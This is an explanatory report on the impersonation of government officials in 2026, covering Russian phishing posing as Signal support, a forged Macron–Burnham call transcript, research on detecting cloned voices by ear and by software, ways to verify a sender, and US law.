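Russian intelligence has done more damage of this kind without imitating any official. On 26 June 2026 the FBI warned that several groups of Russian operatives, including officers of the Federal Security Service (FSB), were posing as messaging apps' automated support services. Their targets included current and former officials in the United States and other countries, military personnel, journalists and Ukrainian officials. Both of the FBI's sample messages concerned Signal (Muncaster, 2026, *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*).

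The operatives use the false support account to ask for a verification code or PIN and, more recently, for the backup recovery key, a code that unlocks the stored copy of a user's past private and group conversations. Opening a new account with the same phone number doesn't help, because the old key still works. The user has to generate a new key in the app's settings, and even that protects only later backups, since the operatives may already have downloaded an earlier one.

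In March, the two Dutch intelligence services said that some Dutch government employees had fallen victim to the campaign on Signal and WhatsApp. By contrast, whoever impersonated Rubio with a cloned voice is not known to have obtained anything.

An impersonator usually does not need to clone a real person to get a six-digit code. A request from "Signal support" is dull and plausible, and the target does not have to recognise anybody. A wrong word, a strange tone or a call to the real minister's office can expose someone impersonating a minister. A clone is most useful when the target would obey only a particular person, as with a large payment or a political favour.

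### Money and false instructions

The victim in Singapore lost several times what Massimo Moratti had paid the Crosetto impersonator. In both cases a private person lost the money, and the state whose minister was impersonated lost nothing directly.

In the Mexican case, the fraud was closer to government business. Investigators documented an attempt to deceive a company that makes technology for high-security identity documents. The callers allegedly offered it a contract in return for a large amount of cash. A company that accepted such an offer would have to confess to attempted bribery to report the fraud, which may be one reason a group could operate for five years.

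Some of the group's alleged requests would have done harm even if no money had changed hands. A public servant might hire someone or release a payment early because a governor seems to have asked for it. This requires no hacking, and the paperwork would look regular. Neither Diario Amanecer nor Aristegui Noticias identifies an official who complied, so it is unclear how often this worked. In 2025, a person impersonating Wiles made a similar request when they asked a legislator for a list of possible pardons, which one person could have supplied quickly and without permission.

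### Doubt about genuine messages

Every known impersonation also makes it harder for the real official to communicate. If Wiles now writes to a European leader, a careful leader will have someone verify the message. This normally delays a reply by minutes, but the delay could do more harm in a crisis.

Officials can exploit the same doubt by blaming an impostor for a genuine message they regret. No official did this in the 2026 cases described here. In the December dispute, two governments truthfully denied that a conversation had taken place, and a third refused to accept the denial.

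### The forged call between Macron and Burnham

On 1 December an anonymous user of the blogging site Medium, "well-wisher81", posted a purported transcript of a telephone call between Burnham and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. In it the two agree that the war in Ukraine must go on until 2029 and consider blockading Crimea and Kaliningrad, Russia's exclave on the Baltic. Russian media reported on it the next day and dated the call to 16 October, according to Dominican Republic Post's *UK, France ambassadors summoned by Russia after 'fake' call* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera.

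Moscow reacted at once. According to Meduza's *Russia summoned the French and British ambassadors to its Foreign Ministry* (2026), on 3 December the Kremlin accused France and Britain of seeking a nuclear war, the defence ministry threatened to "respond decisively and appropriately", and the foreign ministry summoned both ambassadors. The British ambassador spent about half an hour at the foreign ministry the next day. France said it would protest to the Russian chargé d'affaires in Paris.

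There is enough evidence to treat the transcript as a fabrication. London and Paris both said no such call had taken place, though their denials alone would not be conclusive because they would also have reason to deny a genuine leak. The blog had no earlier posts and, by Meduza's count, 16 followers. Its author did not explain where the transcript came from, and the text reportedly contained several grammatical errors. Russian officials insisted it was authentic without offering evidence, according to ABC News' *Russia summons UK, French ambassadors over Macron-Burnham transcript branded fake* (2026).

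Anonymous sources close to the Kremlin told Meduza that the Social Design Agency, a team of political strategists that works with Russia's presidential administration, created the hoax. Its involvement would explain how a post on an unknown blog reached the national media within a day, but nobody has published documents to support the claim.

The transcript is a forged record, not an impersonation. Nobody called Burnham pretending to be Macron or wrote to Macron pretending to be Burnham, so there was no target who could have become suspicious and checked. The forger only needed people to read the transcript and did not have to clone a voice.

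### Whether a false message could start a crisis

In the cases known so far, no impersonation has pushed a government into a confrontation, though officials and commentators often fear that a convincing message in a leader's name could. Burnham broke off contact, Cardin ended the call, and the false Rubio apparently got no further than voicemail. Most of the people who did act on false messages handed over money. To start a crisis, an impersonator would have to reach someone able to order something serious, and that person would have to give the order before an aide, an embassy or the supposed sender discovered the deception. Most such decisions pass through several people, any of whom might call to check.

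The forged transcript came closest, with talk of nuclear war within two days. But it probably did not deceive the Russian government. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the transcript made European participation in peace talks "very problematic", and the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, called the affair a coordinated campaign to keep Europeans out of the negotiations. Moscow had already opposed their presence. If the institute is right, the forgery gave Moscow a pretext for a quarrel it wanted, and better caller verification would not have prevented the quarrel. By 4 December the consequences were still diplomatic: summonses, protests and threats.

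The known cases offer limited reassurance because they are mostly attempts that someone noticed. The Burnham exchange became public because officials talked to Politico, and an impersonator who had obtained a useful answer from another leader would have good reason to keep quiet. The known targets also had time to check, as Burnham did when he could stop replying and let his embassy make enquiries. A minister with only a few minutes to answer a message apparently sent by an ally during an exchange of fire would find it much harder to tell whether the message was genuine.

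## Detecting a cloned voice and verifying the sender

Someone who receives a voicemail apparently from a minister can listen for anything odd, run the recording through detection software, or ask the minister whether they sent it. Researchers have tested the first two methods in some detail, and a target cannot safely rely on either.

### What listeners can hear

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, the service that produced the fake Biden robocall. In their first test, 304 people listened to pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some voices might be AI-generated. When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the median listener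 still answered "same" in 83.3% of trials. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was only 11.1%, so listeners were not simply answering "same" to everything.

In the second test, another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones.

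The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips and 76.7% for unscripted ones, though the researchers could not fully separate the effects of spontaneity and length. If the pattern holds, short, prepared voicemails like those sent in Marco Rubio's name are among the hardest recordings to judge. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a caller open-ended questions, which is impossible with a voicemail.

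People may be growing more suspicious without getting better at spotting fakes. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game and compared the results with those of a similar study from 2021. Accuracy on fakes had barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real recordings had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. They attribute the fall to growing distrust of real speech, though the two studies used different recordings, which may explain some of it. The 71.2% also includes fakes from many older systems. Accuracy was 61.3% on fakes from commercial services, which an impersonator is more likely to use, almost exactly what Barrington and colleagues found.

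In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners showed the opposite bias and leaned towards calling clones human. Brief training does not seem to help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of speech labelled "human" or "AI". Afterwards, the listeners' brains responded differently to the two kinds of speech, but they hardly improved at telling them apart.

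*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest score. Its 22 participants heard the openings of 16 scam calls, half read by AI voices and half by people, and classified only 37.5% correctly. They could also answer "uncertain", which counted as wrong, so 50% is not a fair benchmark, although the researchers call the score below chance. A separate measure, which compares how often listeners said "AI" to each kind of clip, showed that they could barely tell the two apart. The study was small and used generic AI voices, not clones of specific people.

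The study's evidence about confidence is more useful. Participants took pauses and "um" as signs of a human speaker, although the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both the human and AI voices. Many were "very confident" about clips that most of the group got wrong. Those who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes averaged 6.4 correct answers out of 16, compared with 6.0 for all participants.

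### Why two experiments disagree about clones

Clones seem less convincing in *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a collection of 124,876 same-or-different judgements by 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. When a clone followed a real recording of the same person, listeners judged the two voices to be the same person's in 59% of responses, compared with 83% in the earlier study.

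Differences in the real recordings probably explain much of this gap. VIPBench listeners answered "different" in 31% of responses to two real recordings of one person. Those recordings came from interviews and podcasts, where the setting and the speaker's manner could vary. When both clips came from the same recording, the figure fell to 9%. The speakers in the 2025 study recorded everything through one web application, probably in a single sitting, so their voices had less chance to vary. Replacing a real clip with a clone reduced "same" answers by about 10 percentage points in VIPBench and 17 in the 2025 study. The studies averaged their results differently, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think the VIPBench clones were worse.

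The choice of cloning system and speaker matters too. VIPBench mainly used Cartesia's Sonic 3 instead of ElevenLabs, and deliberately included speakers from five regional and ethnic groups. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, had 67 Mandarin speakers rate clones from three services. The ratings varied by service, and clones of people with a standard accent sounded closer to the original than clones of people with a heavy regional accent.

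Familiarity probably explains less than the word "celebrity" suggests, because listeners did not correctly name the first speaker in 78% of the VIPBench judgements. Earlier research that Tang and Groh cite found that people are better at recognising familiar voices across different recordings, but this does not show that they are better at rejecting clones of those voices.

A foreign minister who gets a voicemail that appears to be from Rubio is in a different situation from the participants in either experiment. The minister hears one message, can compare it only with a memory of Rubio's voice, and is thinking about what Rubio wants. The name on the screen and the subject of the message both suggest that the voice is real. Barrington and colleagues expect people in such situations to be easier to fool than attentive participants. But the experiments also leave out the strange requests and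 wrong answers that exposed the fake Klitschko and made some targets of the fake Susie Wiles suspicious.

### A worked example

Nobody knows what share of the voice messages an office receives in officials' names uses a cloned voice, but suppose it is one in 100. Of 10,000 messages, 100 would be cloned and 9,900 real. Suppose also that staff can tell cloned voices from real ones as well as the listeners in the 2025 study, who called 60.8% of clones fake (the hit rate) and 32.6% of real voices fake (the false-alarm rate).

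- The staff judge 61 false messages and 3,227 genuine ones to be false. Only 1.8% of the messages they judge false really are.
- They judge 39 false messages and 6,673 genuine ones to be genuine. About 0.6% of the messages they judge genuine are false.

If the risk that a message is fake starts at 1%, listening to it raises the risk to 1.8% if it sounds fake and lowers it to 0.6% if it sounds genuine. A message that sounds fake is therefore still genuine about 98 times in 100, so recipients can't decide whether to trust a message by listening alone.

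The result depends heavily on the assumed share of fake messages. If half were fake, perhaps because the office already knew that someone was impersonating the official, 65% of the messages judged fake would be fake, but so would 37% of those judged genuine. In either case, judging a voice fake multiplies the odds that the message is fake by about 1.9 (60.8 divided by 32.6), and judging it genuine multiplies them by about 0.6 (39.2 divided by 67.4).

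If the office called back only when a voice sounded wrong, it would make nearly 3,300 calls and still miss 39 of the 100 clones. It would do better to choose which messages to check based on what the sender asks for.

### Automatic detectors

Detection software gives each recording a score, and the user sets a threshold that separates real from fake. A stricter threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech. At one threshold, the share of fakes the software misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Researchers usually report this share, called the equal error rate, which would be 50% for random guessing.

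Phone networks and messaging apps compress speech, which can remove the traces that detectors look for. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) built a simple detector whose equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the compression differed from that in the speech used to build it. Compression can also make genuine speech look fake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that a detector trained to associate compression artefacts with AI may flag a real message from a voice-messaging app, which would be a serious fault in a tool for checking voicemails on Signal.

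Performance also drops on material from outside the laboratory. Schäfer and Steinebach (2026) tested five detectors in *Reality Check*. The lowest equal error rate was 5.9% on a standard research collection, 10.6% on an older set of celebrity recordings from social media, and 37.9% on a newer set, mostly from Instagram. These figures make the detectors look more reliable than they would be in use, because researchers calculate the equal-error threshold from the test recordings, whereas a real user has to choose a threshold beforehand. With one common preset threshold, three of the detectors classed every full-length recording in the newer set as genuine.

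Detectors also did poorly on politicians' voices. In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences*, Gris, Casanova and colleagues (2026) made 36,000 full or partial fakes from 2,000 recordings of 40 speakers in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. The best of three detectors had an equal error rate of 33.8%, compared with 1.14% on a standard laboratory test. It flagged 42% of the genuine speeches as fake, and the other two flagged more than 90%.

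Some commercial products do much better. In a test by Podonos, which evaluates speech systems, Resemble AI's detector missed 1.4% of fakes and wrongly flagged 2.5% of real recordings, according to Biometric Update's *aurigin ai shows top tier audio deepfake detection accuracy*. Another commercial detector wrongly flagged 53.7% of real recordings, and the open-source ones were right less than two-thirds of the time. A buyer therefore needs to know how a product performs on the kind of audio the office receives.

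The table applies the earlier assumption, 100 false messages in 10,000, to the listeners and two of the detectors.

| Who or what judges | False messages caught | Genuine messages flagged | Share of flagged messages that are false | Share of unflagged messages that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners (Barrington and colleagues) | 61 | 3,227 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Best detector on Brazilian speeches (Gris and colleagues) | 75 | 4,159 | 1.8% | 0.4% |
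| Resemble AI's detector (Biometric Update) | 99 | 248 | 28% | 0.015% |

On the Brazilian recordings, the best detector did little better than a listener's guess. Resemble AI's detector would be useful if it did as well on an office's own messages, though most of its alarms would still be false.

*Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud* (Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, 2026) found that detectors did poorly on verified fraudulent advertisements. Adding artificial noise and compression to the training data helped a little, and adding recordings from real frauds helped much more. Developers could presumably train detectors on real impersonations of officials too if governments released the recordings.

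Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI made the voice. It would not flag a human mimic, and it could not be used on a text exchange like Andy Burnham's.

### Checks that do not depend on hearing

In its May 2025 warning, the FBI advised people to listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice to tell a real voice from a clone, but acknowledged that the two can sound "nearly identical". Tone is a weak clue, because people in the experiments were bad at telling real voices from clones by ear. Word choice is a better one, because a clone copies only the sound of a voice, and the impersonator still has to know what the official would say. But a language model can imitate an official's style, and a short message offers little to go on. An odd tone or phrase is a reason to verify the caller's identity, but callers who sound right need to be verified too.

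The FBI's other advice is sounder. Bhatti and colleagues likewise recommend that authentication stop relying on human perception.

Checking through a separate channel, as the foreign ministers did when they called the State Department about Rubio's supposed texts, works however good the clone is, because the target does not rely on the voice. The check fails if the impersonator also controls the second channel. If an impersonator has taken over the official's Signal account, a call through Signal may reach the impersonator, and a number supplied in the suspicious message is useless. The target needs another route, such as the switchboard of the official's department or an aide they have met.

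Perhaps more often, urgency or the official's rank keeps people from calling back to check at all. An office can make calling back easier by requiring the same check for everyone, so that it implies no personal suspicion, and by having senior people say in advance that they expect it.

Diplomats often deal with people they have never met, and a newly appointed minister may have no trusted number for a foreign counterpart. Burnham had been prime minister for only four weeks when his exchange with the false Wiles became public. In such cases, the two governments' embassies or foreign ministries can confirm the contact. This takes longer than answering a text, but the embassies and ministries usually have established ways of reaching each other.

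A code word tests whether the caller knows something that an impersonator cannot get by copying a voice. The two people must agree on it beforehand, preferably in person, so it cannot help with a first contact. If they send it in a chat, anyone who later takes over either account may be able to read it. An impersonator could also trick one of them into revealing the word and then use it on the other. A code word is more suitable for a minister and a few close aides than for a minister and dozens of foreign counterparts.

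Refusing to share authentication codes is the simplest rule, because the target does not have to work out who is asking. No genuine official needs someone else's login code, and the rule applies even when the request comes from a friend's real account. But it protects only the account and does not prevent a bank transfer or an indiscreet conversation. Some impersonators now ask for a backup recovery key or a click on "approve" instead, so the rule has to cover those requests too.

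### US law

US law covers much of this conduct, whether or not the impersonator uses AI. Section 912 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to pretend to be a federal officer or employee and either act in that role or use it to demand or obtain money, a document or anything else of value. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, while wire fraud, which covers schemes that use electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception, normally carries up to 20 years.

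Section 912 does not apply to someone who poses as a state governor, so prosecutors would need state law or a fraud charge. Section 915 covers people who pose as foreign officials to defraud, but only officials accredited to the United States, such as ambassadors, so it may not apply to the caller who posed as Ukraine's former foreign minister to Senator Ben Cardin.

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the federal identity fraud statute lists a "voice print" as a means of identifying a person. They object to the term because a voice varies with the speaker's health, mood and surroundings, and no evidence shows that everyone has a unique and stable one. A defendant could argue on similar grounds that synthetic speech resembling an official is not that official's voice print. Prosecutors could often avoid the dispute because impersonators also use the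 official's name, which the statute covers too.

Members of Congress have proposed heavier penalties for people who impersonate officials with AI. Such a law might deter some amateurs, but prosecutors would have to prove that the offender used AI, which existing offences do not require.

Finding the impersonator is usually harder than finding an offence to charge. In the Biden robocall case, investigators could reach the people, payments and phone companies involved, and the Mexican police could seize their suspects' phones. When an impersonator is abroad and uses software-generated numbers and a false display name, the records investigators need may be held by companies in several countries. Even if they identify the account's user, an American court generally cannot try someone who never appears before it, and some countries, including Russia, do not extradite their own citizens.

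Stopping the money can be easier than catching the impersonators. Italian investigators froze the payments made to someone impersonating Guido Crosetto within about two weeks of the calls. Freezing payments doesn't help when an impersonator takes a contact list or learns what a government is prepared to concede.
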